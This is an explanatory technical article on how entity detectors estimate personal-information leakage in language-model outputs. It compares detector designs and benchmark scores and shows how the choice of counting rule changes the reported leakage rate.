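# Measuring personal information leakage from language-model outputs with entity detectors

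## What is personal information in a model's output, and when is it a leak?

A language model is a program that continues text, and its continuations sometimes contain the names, email addresses, phone numbers or other details of real people. A leak occurs when the model discloses such a detail to someone who should not get it from the model. Researchers and vendors commonly estimate how often this happens by running an entity detector over a large number of outputs. The detector is a program that marks spans of text as belonging to a class, such as name or email address. They then report the detected-entity rate, which is the share of outputs in which the detector marks at least one item. This rate is easy to compute, but it counts strings that look like personal information, including those that have nothing to do with a real person.

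### Why a model can write an address that never existed

A model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of one. Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software then draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the step. Lukas, Salem and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models*, write the probability of a whole sequence as a product, which in expanded form is:

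Pr(w₁, …, wₙ) = Pr(w₁) × Pr(w₂ | w₁) × … × Pr(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

Each factor is the probability of one token given all the tokens before it. The formula includes no check against real addresses. After the words "please send an email to", training has made address-like tokens probable, so the software may draw a common first name, a full stop, a common surname, an @ sign and a familiar domain. The resulting address is plausible but may belong to nobody. The same procedure can also reproduce a real address if the training text repeated it so often that each piece makes the next nearly certain.

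Models both reproduce real personal details and invent them, and invention seems to be far more common. Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues (2026), in *On the Privacy of LLMs*, gave GPT-Neo-1.3B, an early open model, 5,000 prompts that invite contact details, and repeated the run three times. An average run produced 1,632 distinct strings formatted as email addresses. Only 27 of them matched addresses in the Enron emails, a public collection of about half a million messages in the model's training data. For ten-digit phone numbers, 15 of 939 matched. The researchers checked only against the Enron emails, so some of the unmatched strings may be real details from elsewhere in the training data.

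### What counts as personal information

Personally identifiable information (PII) is the American term. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines it as information that can serve to "distinguish or trace an individual's identity, either alone or when combined" with other details about the same person. An older NIST manual, *Guide to Protecting the Confidentiality of Personally Identifiable Information (PII)* (McCallister, Grance and Scarfone, 2010), defines distinguishing people as identifying them, as a passport number does, and tracing them as working out a specific aspect of their activities or status, for which a log of user actions may be enough. A list of credit scores alone doesn't distinguish anyone, but it probably would if it included ages, addresses and genders.

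The manual also distinguishes linked information, which already appears with other data about the person, from linkable information, which someone could connect to the person through public records or a search engine. A phone number without a name is at least linkable, and McCallister and colleagues list mobile, business and personal numbers as examples of PII.

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines personal data as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". A person is identifiable if someone could identify them, directly or indirectly, by any means that anyone is reasonably likely to use, given the cost, the time and the available technology. Those means include singling a person out from a group. The regulation does not cover truly anonymous information or information about the dead. White reported in *EU member states finalize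 Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that in October 2026 the EU's member states agreed to keep the definition unchanged in their position on the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws. Talks with the European Parliament were still to come.

Neither definition is a list of string formats. An archived US government page, *Personally Identifiable Information (PII)*, reproduces White House budget office guidance that deciding whether something is PII requires "a case-by-case assessment of the specific risk" that someone could identify a person from it. An entity detector assigns text to classes without assessing that risk.

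The classes fit some kinds of PII much better than others. *The Text Anonymization Benchmark (TAB)* (Pilán, Lison and colleagues, 2022), which annotates 1,268 court cases for details that could identify a person, distinguishes direct identifiers from quasi-identifiers. A direct identifier is unique to one person and can identify them by itself, such as a full name, mobile number, email address or bank account. A quasi-identifier identifies a person only in combination with others. Gender, birth date and postal code together single out between 63 and 87% of the US population. Employer, nationality, past travels and number of criminal convictions are also quasi-identifiers. Pilán and colleagues consider the possible types unbounded, which is a problem for any program that uses a fixed set of classes.

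Text that is plainly PII is not always a leak when it appears in an output, because a leak also depends on who receives the information and in what setting. McCallister and colleagues imagine two lists with the same fields (name, address, phone number), one of subscribers to a general-interest newsletter and the other of undercover police officers. The entries look alike, but the consequences of disclosure are very different. Information can also be known to many people without being public. Lukas and colleagues give the example of a home address that circulates among a group of email users.

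### One phone number, six possible origins

Suppose a model's output contains ten digits in the usual North American grouping of three, three and four, and a detector marks them as a phone number.

The ten-digit string that the detector labels a phone number may instead be an order number or an older ISBN. In that case the detector has made an error and there is no leak. If the digits are a patient's record number or a bank account number, the detector has assigned the wrong class, but the string is still PII.

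The model may also have made up a phone number that no one holds. This is not a leak either, because the output reveals nothing about anyone. Under the legal definitions, such a number is not even PII, since it identifies no one. Developers of detectors would still normally count the mark as correct, because they set out to find text of the class "phone number".

A phone number that a model invents may also belong to a real person, because so many of the possible combinations are in use. *El extraño caso del hombre cuyo número de teléfono…* (Pérez Colomé, 2026) describes a man whose number Gemini and ChatGPT gave out as the contact for cosmetic clinics and online pharmacies. Between August and October he received at least eight calls or messages from their customers. Eileen Guo's article, which appeared in Slovenian in June 2026 as Monitor's *Klepetalniki razkrivajo zasebne telefonske številke*,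 opens with a Reddit user who had about a month of calls from strangers looking for a lawyer, a designer or a locksmith, reportedly because Google's generative AI had sent them to him. The calls alone don't show whether a system invented the number or copied it from somewhere.

If it did invent them, the harm is real but "leak" is the wrong word for it. The callers learned nothing true about the man, not even that the number was his. In guidance on removing identities from government data, NIST (2023) says that confidentiality is breached when the use of a person's own data improves what others can infer about that person. That criterion carries over fairly well here. An invented number uses no one's data, so the failure is one of accuracy, which McCallister and colleagues treat as a separate duty from confidentiality. The law may treat a false detail about a named person differently, since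 the EU definition does not require personal data to be true.

It is usually harder to tell whether a model has leaked an email address than a phone number, because anyone who knows an employee's name and the company's format can often guess the address, and so can a model. Makhlouf and colleagues count an address of the form first.last@enron.com as leaked if it was in the training data, even though the model may have followed the pattern instead of copying, because either way the output exposes a real person's contact details. That is defensible where the address identifies its owner, but their count of leaks can include addresses the model guessed.

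A fourth possibility is that the number is real and its holder wants people to have it. A company's switchboard number is not information about any individual, so it is hardly personal data. An employee's direct line is PII, but McCallister and colleagues see no need to keep it confidential when an organisation publishes a directory of work numbers so that the public can call. The same goes for the office number that a politician prints on leaflets, but not for the politician's private mobile number, even if a newspaper once obtained it. Telling the two apart requires knowing how each number became available.

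The model may also have copied the digits from its prompt. If the user typed the number and asked for a tidier version of the message, there is no leak. Makhlouf and colleagues avoid counting such cases by searching only the model's continuation, so that "values the adversary typed are not credited to the model". Many products also retrieve passages from a database and add them to the prompt, and these cases are harder to judge. An assistant that finds a plumber's number in the user's own inbox has not leaked it, but a customer-service system that gives one customer's number to another has leaked the company's records. Retraining the model would not fix that leak, because the fault lies in what the system let the retrieval step fetch for that user.

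The last origin, and the one most research on the subject has in mind, is a private number that was in the training data and that the model reproduces because of it. This is memorisation, and when the number reaches a stranger it is a leak of the training data. It can happen without a clever attack. Makhlouf and colleagues prompted GPT-J-6B, the largest of their seven models, with only an email header whose fields were all blank, and 5,000 such prompts produced on average 374 real addresses and 76 real phone numbers from the Enron messages. When the prompts were the opening words of real training emails, the phone numbers rose to 180. A match with the training data is strong evidence for this origin, but it is not proof when the string is guessable. Anyone could already have found these numbers in the Enron messages, which are public and which researchers use as a stand-in for non-public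 data.

Memorised text can reveal more about a person than it states. Lukas and colleagues consider a model fine-tuned (trained further) on notes about cancer patients. Anyone who knows this and extracts a patient's name learns that the person had cancer, even though the output never mentions the disease. Statisticians would call this attribute disclosure, which reveals a sensitive fact about a person, as opposed to identity disclosure, which reveals who the person is.

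### What the detector has to go on

In five of the six cases the ten digits are a phone number, and a detector that works well marks all five the same way. The detector receives text and returns the position and class of each item. The text doesn't show where the digits came from, whether anyone answers at that number, or whether the user was entitled to it. Surrounding words help with the first case, since "order no." before the digits is a good hint. They help much less with the others, because a model can write "her private mobile is" as fluently before an invented number as before a real one.

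Separating the cases requires information from outside the output, which a detected-entity rate does not use. Comparing the output with the prompt and the retrieved documents can show that the number was copied from them, and searching the training data can show whether it was available to memorise. Checking whether the number is published requires a directory. Whether the user was entitled to the number depends on the product's access rules.

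### Two meanings of "false positive"

Two standard measures of a detector's performance are precision, the share of its marks that are correct, and recall, the share of the items present in the text that it finds. Suppose a batch of outputs contains twelve phone numbers. A detector marks ten strings, eight of which are phone numbers, and misses the other four numbers, perhaps because the model spelled out the digits as words. Its precision is 8/10, or 80%, and its recall is 8/12, or about 67%.

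Now suppose that someone traces each of the ten marked strings to its origin.

| Origin of the marked string | Marks | Phone number? | Leak? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An order number and a book number | 2 | No | No |
| Invented, nobody's number | 4 | Yes | No |
| Invented, happens to be someone's | 1 | Yes | No |
| Published business line | 1 | Yes | No |
| Copied from the user's own prompt | 1 | Yes | No |
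| Private number memorised in training | 1 | Yes | Yes |

The program's marks include two false positives if every phone number counts as correct, but nine if only leaks count, so its precision for leaks is 10%. If one of the four numbers it missed was also a memorised private number, it found one of two leaks, and its recall for leaks is 50%.

People use "false positive" for both detector errors and correctly marked strings that are not leaks, often without saying which they mean. Better detection reduces only the first kind. In this example, a perfect phone-number detector would mark all twelve numbers and nothing else, and ten of those marks would still not be leaks. When a vendor advertises a low false-positive rate for a detector, the rate normally refers to detector errors, and a buyer would be wrong to read it as a promise about leaks.

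## How do entity detectors find personal information, and how often are they wrong?

An entity detector can recognise an item by its form, by the words around it, or by a combination of the two. One sentence is enough to compare the main designs:

> Nora Whitfield heard Satya Nadella speak, paid with card 4111 1111 1111 1111 and left her number, 214-555-0134.

Nora Whitfield stands for a private person, and Satya Nadella is the chief executive of Microsoft. Payment companies publish the card number for testing, and the phone number comes from a range that the North American telephone system reserves for fiction.

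### Patterns and validity checks

The simplest detector is a list of regular expressions, which are patterns that describe the form of a string. A pattern for US phone numbers might match three digits, three more and then four, with optional dashes, dots or spaces between them. The program marks every match in the text. In the example, it finds the phone number and, with a second pattern, the card number. It misses both names, and a pattern that matched any two capitalised words would also match job titles, companies and places.

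Many harmless strings have the same shape as a card or phone number, so developers add checks. Card numbers end in a check digit, which the Luhn formula tests. Starting from the right, the program doubles every second digit, subtracts 9 from any result above 9 and adds up all the digits. The total must be a multiple of 10, which is true for only one in ten random strings of digits. The example card's total is 30, so it passes.

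Phone numbers and US Social Security numbers have no check digit, and the rules for them are much weaker. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026) uses such rules to generate realistic fake numbers, and a detector can use them to check whether a string could be a real number. In a North American phone number, the area code and the three digits after it must both begin with 2 to 9. In a Social Security number, the first three digits must be between 001 and 899 but not 666, and neither the next two digits nor the last four can be all zeros. Of random ten-digit strings, 64% satisfy the phone number rules, and about 89% of random nine-digit strings satisfy the Social Security number rules.

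Both numbers in the example pass the detector's checks, although neither belongs to anyone. To drop them, the detector needs a list of known placeholders, including test card numbers, fictional phone ranges and sample addresses such as those at example.com. It can still flag placeholders that are missing from the list.

A strict check can also give a good detector a low score. Developers usually combine precision (P) and recall (R) into a single score, F1 = 2PR/(P + R), which is high only when both are high. The detector *pii-master-ner-m 0.3.1*, on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, discards card numbers that fail the Luhn test. Its developer reports that 88% of the card numbers in its training corpus fail, so its F1 for cards on that corpus is only about 0.18. The developer considers it correct to discard these numbers. Since 90% of random digit strings would fail, whoever built the corpus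 probably did not calculate check digits.

### Labelling every token

Names need a different method, named entity recognition (NER), which marks the names of people, places, organisations and similar items in running text. Most NER systems use token classification, in which a neural network computes the probability of every possible label for each token.

Privacy Filter, a detector that OpenAI released in April 2026, finds personal information by labeling each token. Its model card lists eight classes, such as private person and private phone (OpenAI, 2026). Each class has four labels, for a span's first token, its middle tokens, its last token and a span of only one token. One more label marks ordinary text, so the network chooses among 8 × 4 + 1 = 33 labels for each token.

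Choosing the most probable label for each token separately can produce an invalid sequence of labels. In a made-up example where each word is one token, the network gives "Nora" a probability of 0.6 for the beginning of a name, 0.3 for a one-token name and 0.1 for ordinary text. It gives "Whitfield" 0.45 for ordinary text, 0.40 for the end of a name and 0.15 for a one-token name. Choosing the top label for each word would label "Nora" as the beginning of a name but leave the name without an end.

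The decoder, the step that turns labels into spans, therefore compares whole sequences of labels and excludes the impossible ones. "Beginning, end" scores 0.6 × 0.40 = 0.24, while "one-token name, ordinary text" scores 0.3 × 0.45 = 0.135, so the decoder chooses the first and marks "Nora Whitfield" as one span. Privacy Filter uses the Viterbi algorithm, which finds the best permitted sequence without trying every one. Users can also adjust how readily the decoder starts, continues and ends a span. If it starts spans more readily and ends them less readily, it produces more and longer spans, which raises recall but usually lowers precision.

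### Why finding a name is not the same as finding PII

A general NER model marks both Satya Nadella and Nora Whitfield because both are people's names, whether or not they are PII in that text. *SPY* (Savkin, Ionov and Konovalov, 2025) tests whether detectors can make this distinction, counting only personal details of each text's author as PII. A language model, Llama-3-70B, was used to write legal questions and medical consultations, work in invented personal details of the author, and then add names, links and phone numbers unconnected with the author.

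Presidio, Microsoft's widely used open-source detector, had a recall of 79.4% but a precision of 17.9% on names in the legal questions. It found most of the question writers' names, but more than four in five of the items it marked were something else. Savkin and colleagues trained a small language model for the task, which reached a recall of 93.2% and a precision of 87.4%. They trained it on one subject area and tested it on the other, but the same procedure generated both sets of texts, so the model may have learned where that procedure tends to put a writer's details.

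The SPY rule is also narrower than the legal definitions of PII. A relative's name in a patient's letter is PII about the relative, but marking it would count as an error under the SPY rule. Presidio's precision would be higher under a broader rule, though a detector that marks every name would still make errors such as marking Nadella.

### Combining methods, and choosing a threshold

Presidio runs patterns, validity checks and an NER model side by side. Each component returns a span, a class and a confidence score, and related words nearby can raise the score. Presidio then keeps the spans whose score reaches a threshold.

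Suppose the phone pattern alone scores 0.3 and the word "number" just before the digits raises the score to 0.6. With a threshold of 0.4, Presidio marks the phone number in the example sentence but would ignore the same digits in a table without a nearby heading. A threshold of 0.2 would catch both, but it would also mistake many order numbers for phone numbers. The best threshold depends on the text, and the developer of the Hugging Face detector warns that one tuned on one corpus may not suit another.

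GLiNER, a family of small models, also uses a threshold but lets the user choose the classes by supplying a list of labels with the sentence, such as "person", "phone number" and "payment card". The model converts the labels and the candidate spans into vectors, scores how well each span fits each label, and returns the pairs that score above the threshold. The user can add another label, such as "street address", without retraining the model.

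Zaratiana, Lewis and Hurn-Maloney (2026), in *GLiNER2-PII*, trained a detector with 42 classes of personal information. The classes can overlap, so a full name also contains a first name and a last name. On the SPY legal questions, the detector had a recall of 0.722 and a precision of 0.354, and it tended to mark too many things as names, including product names and common nouns. A language model wrote the SPY texts, so this result is not good evidence that the detector works on real text. Zaratiana and colleagues describe the texts as naturally occurring and take the result as such evidence.

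### Detectors built for personal information

Some developers train a token classifier specifically on personal information. StarPII, according to its Hugging Face entry, is an NER model for finding PII in code datasets. BigCode, an open research project on language models for code, trained it on its *PII dataset*, which has 12,099 samples of about 50 lines each in 31 programming languages. Crowd-workers marked names, usernames, emails, IP addresses, keys, passwords and IDs in the samples. The classes don't include phone numbers or street addresses, so StarPII has no suitable label for the phone number in the example sentence. BigCode warns that the underlying model may struggle with text other than code, but researchers have used StarPII on prose, including synthetic posts.

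In *Unmasking the Reality of PII Masking Models*, Singh and Narayanan (2025) tested StarPII and Presidio on about 17,000 generated texts. When simple prose named the type of item, as in "zip code 209011", StarPII marked nothing in 54% of cases, compared with 3% for Presidio. When the text left out the type, the figures rose to 91% and 12%. Much of the difference comes from types of information that StarPII has no class for. Across the whole test, StarPII marked nothing in 77.5% of the texts about phone numbers, but in only 22.1% of those about email addresses and 23.0% of those about names.

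In the same simple prose, Presidio gave the wrong class to 82.8% of the target items it detected, so the 3% figure does not cover all its errors. The errors that Singh and Narayanan list for the detectors they tested include bank accounts labelled as dates, phone numbers and people.

A high confidence score does not guarantee that a detection is correct. In a help thread about the detector StarPII, Chinglin's *Is there any example code to inference the the-stack dataset with starpii*, a reply shows StarPII marking 196.780.89.78 as an IP address with a score of 0.992. No part of such an address can exceed 255, so a simple validity check would have rejected it.

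OpenAI designed Privacy Filter to make the distinction that ordinary NER misses. Most of its classes apply only to private people, and it is not supposed to mark placeholders. In the example sentence, it should mark Nora Whitfield but not Satya Nadella or, ideally, the test card. It does not always do this in OpenAI's own demonstrations. In the model card, it marks 123 456 7890 as a private phone number, although no North American area code begins with 1. In the sample email published with the release, it masks a product's launch date as a private date, which OpenAI defines as a date that identifies a private person.

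### Asking a language model

A user can also ask a general-purpose language model to list all the personal information in the text. The user can tell it to leave out public figures, and a model that can identify Nadella as a public figure may well leave him out. In *REDACT*, Vats, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) had models return the strings and their classes instead of character positions, which models do not always give reliably. A program then searched the original text for each string, and any string the model had altered or invented remained unmatched.

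Language models are much slower than the other designs. In *Redacting Personal Data*, Yashwant, Sharma and colleagues (2026) measured median times per short document of 0.20 milliseconds for patterns alone and 37.59 for Presidio. Patterns combined with only the name-finding part of spaCy, the NER library that Presidio uses, took 13.48 milliseconds. They give a median of 9,120 milliseconds for a language-model call in a representative workload. At those speeds, processing a million documents one after another would take less than four hours with patterns and spaCy, and more than 100 days with the language model. Calls can run in parallel, but each still costs money, which is probably one reason that large studies of leakage use smaller detectors.

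### Why Presidio can score both 0.195 and 100%

Vats and colleagues tested five detectors on 1,000 synthetic records covering 25 languages and 51 classes of personal information. The table gives F1 over all items pooled. Partial-overlap scoring counts a detector's mark as correct if it has the right class and shares any text with the correct span. Exact scoring also requires the same start and end.

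| Detector | Design | F1, partial overlap | F1, exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Prompted language model | 0.636 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4.1 | Prompted language model | 0.597 | 0.558 |
| OpenAI Privacy Filter | Dedicated token classifier | 0.512 | 0.171 |
| GLiNER | Label-conditioned model | 0.320 | 0.293 |
| Presidio | Patterns and NER | 0.195 | 0.145 |

Newer language models than these two are available, so the top scores probably understate what prompting can now achieve.

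Presidio's recall was 0.23 for items that appear in full and 0.02 for items that appear in part, such as "J. Smith" or the last four digits of a Social Security number. Recall on the partial items was 0.78 for GPT-4.1 and 0.84 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The test also includes masked items such as "[NAME]", and Presidio's recall on those was 0.07. Missing them is less serious when counting leaks, because these masks disclose nothing.

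In the most sensitive classes, which include religion, health and date of birth, Presidio found 7% of the items and Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 77%. Vats and colleagues caution that the synthetic text may have helped the language models by stating such facts unusually clearly.

In November 2026, Yashwant and colleagues reported an apparently opposite result. Presidio caught all 900 personal values in 100 documents, while patterns alone caught 800. The documents were synthetic American résumés that averaged 523 characters and all had the same layout.

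Each résumé contained nine values, five of which were covered by rules added for the test. One rule read the subject's name from a line at the top and removed it wherever it appeared, which covered the first and last names. Extra patterns, written for the formats in the résumés, covered the street address, postal code and date of birth. Presidio itself had to find an email address, two phone numbers and the name of one referee. The generator drew the referee from a list of five names, so the 100 documents tested detection of only five unknown names. Patterns alone missed the referee in all 100 documents and missed nothing else.

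The set of classes also explains part of the gap. A detector that supported only 10 of 51 equally common classes but otherwise made no mistakes would have a recall of about 0.20 and an F1 of about 0.33. Vats and colleagues found that Presidio recovered almost nothing in many of their classes. They also annotated each full name three times, as a full name, a first name and a last name, so a detector that returns only the full name probably misses two of the three items.

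The two tests also had different criteria for success. In the résumé test, a value counted as caught if it no longer appeared in the redacted text, whatever class the detector assigned it. Vats and colleagues required the right class. Yashwant and colleagues measured excessive marking by checking whether 600 business terms survived redaction. All of them did, but only after the researchers added a list of words that Presidio should not treat as people. They say that the 100% applies to their corpus and that they expect misses on messier text.

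Privacy Filter's scores vary almost as much. OpenAI reports an F1 of 0.96 on PII-Masking-300k, a synthetic multilingual test set, after matching the set's classes to its own and leaving out those with no counterpart. Le, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Meddies-PII*, measured scores between 0.370 and 0.794 on fifteen other tests, with the lowest on program code containing passwords and keys. Zaratiana and colleagues measured 0.360 and 0.386 on the two parts of SPY. All three groups developed their own detectors and reported that these did best on the tests they chose, so a detector's published score is a weak guide to its accuracy on someone else's text.

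### Real documents

Nearly all of these results come from synthetic text. An exception is Larson and Leach's audit of RVL-CDIP, a collection of 400,000 scanned pages from lawsuits against American tobacco companies, in which nine people had marked sensitive details by hand. They ran four detectors on the machine-read text of 1,773 pages and measured how many of the pages with a Social Security number each detector found.

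| Detector | Recall for pages with a Social Security number |
|---|---|
| Presidio | 0.97 |
| Google DLP | 0.93 |
| Amazon Comprehend | 0.77 |
| Microsoft Azure | 0.70 |

Presidio is the weakest detector in REDACT but the best here, where it has a pattern for the class being tested and the documents often label the number. The figures measure only recall, so they don't show how many other nine-digit numbers Presidio marked.

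The misses often occurred because the detectors relied on context. A detector that looks for "SSN" near nine digits misses the number when the label is in a column heading far above it, or when a biographical sketch gives the number in brackets after the person's name, without a label. Lowering the detector's threshold might catch such numbers, but it would also flag more nine-digit strings that aren't Social Security numbers.

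Seven of the eleven types of detail that the team had marked, including place of birth, marital status and religion, had no suitable class in any of the four detectors. Home addresses and phone numbers are also among the seven. Some of the detectors look for addresses and phone numbers, but none separates a person's own from an employer's. An office address therefore counts the same as a home address in a detected-entity rate. Larson and Leach concluded that the detectors were unsuitable for their purpose and relied on the hand-made annotations.

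### Names that look like something else

Detectors make errors even on names, the most familiar class, when the names are unusual. *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?* (Pham, Kairouz and colleagues, 2025) used about 12,000 real names that differ by one letter from the name of a place, organisation, syndrome, mineral or bacterium. Each name was put into short texts where it could refer to either a person or the other thing. One example describes finding "traces of Adomite" at a work site and then mentions a culprit who had left. Adomite is a real surname, but models took it for a substance, probably because adamite is a mineral.

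The researchers tested twelve language models, all from 2025 or earlier, on ambiguous names, with common first names as a baseline. GPT-5-mini did best, with an average recall of 0.82 on the ambiguous names and 0.996 on the common ones. The larger GPT-5 averaged 0.62 on the ambiguous names, and its recall was only 0.12 on those that resemble minerals. Flair, an older and much smaller NER model, averaged 0.76, ahead of several of the language models. Most of the models the researchers examined in detail were also inconsistent on at least 10% of the names, recognising them in some texts but missing them in others with the same structure and theme.

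These texts are deliberately difficult. Human volunteers recognised only 66% of the ambiguous names as people and mistook 40% of the non-human names for people. The drop in recall is therefore a poor guide to how often detectors miss names in ordinary text. It does suggest that a detector used to count leaks would miss some people's names much more often than others'.

### Typical errors

A detector can apply its rules correctly and still be wrong. For example, 2147483647 appears often in program code and error messages because it is the largest value a signed 32-bit integer can hold. Its first three digits are a Dallas area code, and the next three are also valid in a phone number, so a pattern detector that accepts ten digits without separators marks it as a phone number unless someone has added it to the placeholder list.

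Detectors also make mistakes when a familiar symbol or word appears in an unfamiliar setting. Singh and Narayanan found that detectors mistake Indian payment IDs, which have the form name@bank, for email addresses. In the résumé test, spaCy sometimes extended a name over a line break into the address below, and it labeled "jack" in "pallet jack" as a person. OpenAI says that Privacy Filter may wrongly mark sample credentials and other random-looking strings, and may miss initials and names that follow regional conventions.

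### How span scoring changes the result

Many errors concern only where a span begins or ends, and the scoring rule decides whether they count. Suppose that the correct answer for the example sentence consists of "Nora Whitfield", the card number and the phone number, and that a detector marks "Nora" and both numbers. Under partial overlap all three marks are correct and F1 is 1. Under exact scoring, "Nora" is a false mark and "Nora Whitfield" is a missed item. Le and colleagues write F1 in terms of true positives (TP), false positives (FP) and false negatives (FN):

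F1 = 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN) = 4/(4 + 1 + 1) ≈ 0.67

Vats and colleagues also use an intermediate rule that requires the overlap to cover at least half of the shorter span. "Nora" would pass because the correct span contains all of it.

A boundary error can be as small as a single space. In the sentence from the StarPII help thread, the detector's mark on the name John includes the space before it. Exact scoring would reject that mark unless the evaluator first trimmed the spaces. It would also reject the mark on the impossible IP address, which stops before the last two digits.

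In REDACT, the scoring rule makes little difference for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which scores 0.636 under partial overlap and 0.602 under exact scoring. Privacy Filter falls from 0.512 to 0.171 and drops below GLiNER, because the text it marks often overlaps the right text but starts or ends in the wrong place.

These differences don't affect a rate that only counts outputs with at least one mark, but they matter when someone looks up the marked strings in the training data. A phone number missing its last two digits may match nothing, or may match many different people's numbers.

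## How is the rate computed, and how much depends on what is counted?

The detected-entity rate would vary from one evaluation to the next even if every detector were perfect, because it also depends on the prompts, the length of the outputs and what the evaluator counts. To compute a rate, an evaluator:

1. chooses a set of prompts;
2. samples one or more outputs for each prompt, with a limit on length and a setting for randomness;
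3. runs the detector over the outputs;
4. keeps the marks that belong to the chosen classes and reach the confidence threshold;
5. counts the outputs that contain a mark, or the marks themselves;
6. divides by the number of outputs, or by some other total.

### Formulas for the main versions

Suppose there are n outputs, and the detector marks kᵢ items in output i, which is tᵢ tokens long. The detected-entity rate is

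rate = (number of outputs with kᵢ ≥ 1) / n

An output with one phone number and an output with forty both add one to this count. Two other versions count every mark:

entities per output = (k₁ + … + kₙ) / n

entities per 1,000 tokens = 1,000 × (k₁ + … + kₙ) / (t₁ + … + tₙ)

A model that repeats one address a hundred times scores high on both measures. An evaluator can remove repeats by counting distinct values. If Vᵢ is the set of strings that the detector marks in output i, the count is |V₁ ∪ … ∪ Vₙ|, the number of distinct strings marked across all n outputs.

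An evaluator who has a list K of private values, taken from the training data or the prompts, can also compute the share of the list that reappears:

share of the list = |K ∩ (V₁ ∪ … ∪ Vₙ)| / |K|

The denominator is now the number of private values instead of the number of outputs. Most invented values are no longer counted, because they aren't on the list of private values.

### Ten outputs, scored in nine ways

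In an invented example, a company fine-tunes a model on its correspondence, which contains the names and email addresses of ten people, including Nora Whitfield. These are the 20 private values in the correspondence. The company then samples ten 50-token outputs from the model, and an error-free detector marks the names, places, email addresses and phone numbers in them.

| Output | Marked items | Marks |
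|---|---|---|
| 1. Recipe | None | 0 |
| 2. Email signature | Whitfield's name and email address, an invented phone number | 3 |
| 3. Travel tip | Lisbon | 1 |
| 4. Answer to a user who typed an email address | None | 0 |
| 5. Contact note | Whitfield's email address | 1 |
| 6. Short biography | Marie Curie, Warsaw, Paris | 3 |
| 7. Poem | None | 0 |
| 8. Tidied version of a user's message | A phone number that the user typed | 1 |
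| 9. Program code | None | 0 |
| 10. Meeting invitation | Whitfield's email address, twice | 2 |

Only the prompts for outputs 4 and 8 contain personal information.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs with at least one mark | 6/10 | 60% |
| Same, but scanning the prompts too | 7/10 | 70% |
| Same, but only emails and phone numbers in outputs | 4/10 | 40% |
| Same, but without items copied from the prompt | 3/10 | 30% |
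| Outputs with a value from the private list | 3/10 | 30% |
| Share of the private list that reappears | 2/20 | 10% |
| Entities per output | 11/10 | 1.1 |
| Entities per 1,000 tokens | 1,000 × 11/500 | 22 |
| Distinct values | | 8 |

The company could truthfully report 70% or 10% for the same ten outputs, in which the model reproduced one person's details. The measures can also rank two models differently. If all 11 marks were in a single output from a second model, its rate would be 10% instead of 60%, but it would still average 1.1 entities per output.

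### Two metrics from September 2025

Zhao and Field (2025), in *Controlled Generation for Private Synthetic Text*, define one metric that counts outputs and one that counts private values. They use language models to write synthetic court documents that should not repeat identifiers from the real ones. Their Private Information Presence Percentage (PIPP) is

PIPP = (1/n) × Σ 𝕀(sᵢ contains private information)

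where sᵢ is an output and 𝕀 is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it isn't. The formula has the same form as the detected-entity rate, but an output counts only if it contains an identifier from the real documents.

The Entity Leakage Percentage (ELP) is the share of private entities that reappear in the model's outputs. How it is calculated depends on how the model receives the real documents. If the prompt contains three real documents as examples, Zhao and Field compute the share of those documents' entities that each output repeats, then average over the outputs. If they fine-tune the model on the documents, they divide the number of distinct entities found anywhere in the outputs by the number in the whole training set.

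| Method | PIPP | ELP |
|---|---|---|
| Three real documents as examples | 50.0% | 30.89% |
| Same, with each document's identifiers listed first and a made-up list for the new one | 3.25% | 0.36% |
| Fine-tuning with such lists | 3.94% | 0.35% |
| Training with added noise (differential privacy) | 1.56% | 0.73% |

Training with noise has about half the PIPP of the second method but twice its ELP. These figures don't show which is safer, because the second method's ELP covers the entities in three documents, while a trained model's ELP covers those in the whole training set.

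Failed outputs can also lower a rate. When Zhao and Field used Presidio instead of human annotators to list the identifiers, the second method's PIPP fell from 3.25% to 0.89%. They attribute this mainly to outputs that were empty or only a few terms long.

### Scores in commercial tools

DataRobot's *PII Leakage*, a benchmark for AI agents, scores a response 1.0 if the benchmark's patterns find nothing and 0.0 if they find at least one item. The average score over a test set is therefore one minus the detected-entity rate. The patterns cover email addresses, phone numbers, Social Security numbers, card numbers and IP addresses, so four of the ten outputs above would fail and the average would be 0.6. Users can switch off some classes, which can only raise the score. An empty response also scores 1.0. The result lists the classes and the number of items in each but omits the strings. This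 protects the data but makes it impossible to count distinct values afterwards.

IBM's *PII evaluation metric* describes its score, between 0.0 and 1.0, as the percentage of personal information in the input or output, but doesn't give the denominator. If the marked items in the ten outputs take up 45 of the 500 tokens, the score could be 0.09 as a share of tokens or 0.6 as the share of outputs with a marked item. The alert limit in that documentation, from May 2025, is 0, so either score would trigger an alert. The newer software library in IBM's *Pii* has a default limit of 0.1, so 0.09 would pass and 0.6 would not.

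ax-foundry's *pii leakage* uses another denominator, the number of statements it extracts as possibly containing personal information. It judges each statement and reports the share that are clean. An output with one private phone number and nine harmless statements would score 0.9 if the tool extracted all ten, but an output containing only the phone number would score 0.

### Two meanings of "PII extraction rate"

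Researchers use "PII extraction rate" both for counts of unverified detections and for counts of matches with training data. *Private Seeds, Public LLMs* (Ma and Rajtmajer, 2026) defines it as the share of synthetic texts in which StarPII marks at least one entity. *PII-Scope* (Nakka, Frikha and colleagues, 2024) defines it as the share of people whose real email address or phone number the model produces when prompted about them. The ten outputs above have a rate of 60% under the first definition but 10% under the second, because the model produced the email address of one of the ten people.

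The word "extraction" by itself usually implies a match with the training data. *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues, 2025) counts an email address as extracted only if it appears in both the training data and an output. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling* (2026) also compares outputs with the training text and reports recall and precision.

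### Length

A longer output has more room for an entity. If every 100 tokens carries a 1% chance of containing one, independently of the rest, the rate for outputs of L tokens is

rate = 1 − 0.99^(L/100)

Outputs of 100 tokens then score 1%, and outputs of 1,000 tokens score 9.6%, although the model writes personal information equally often in both.

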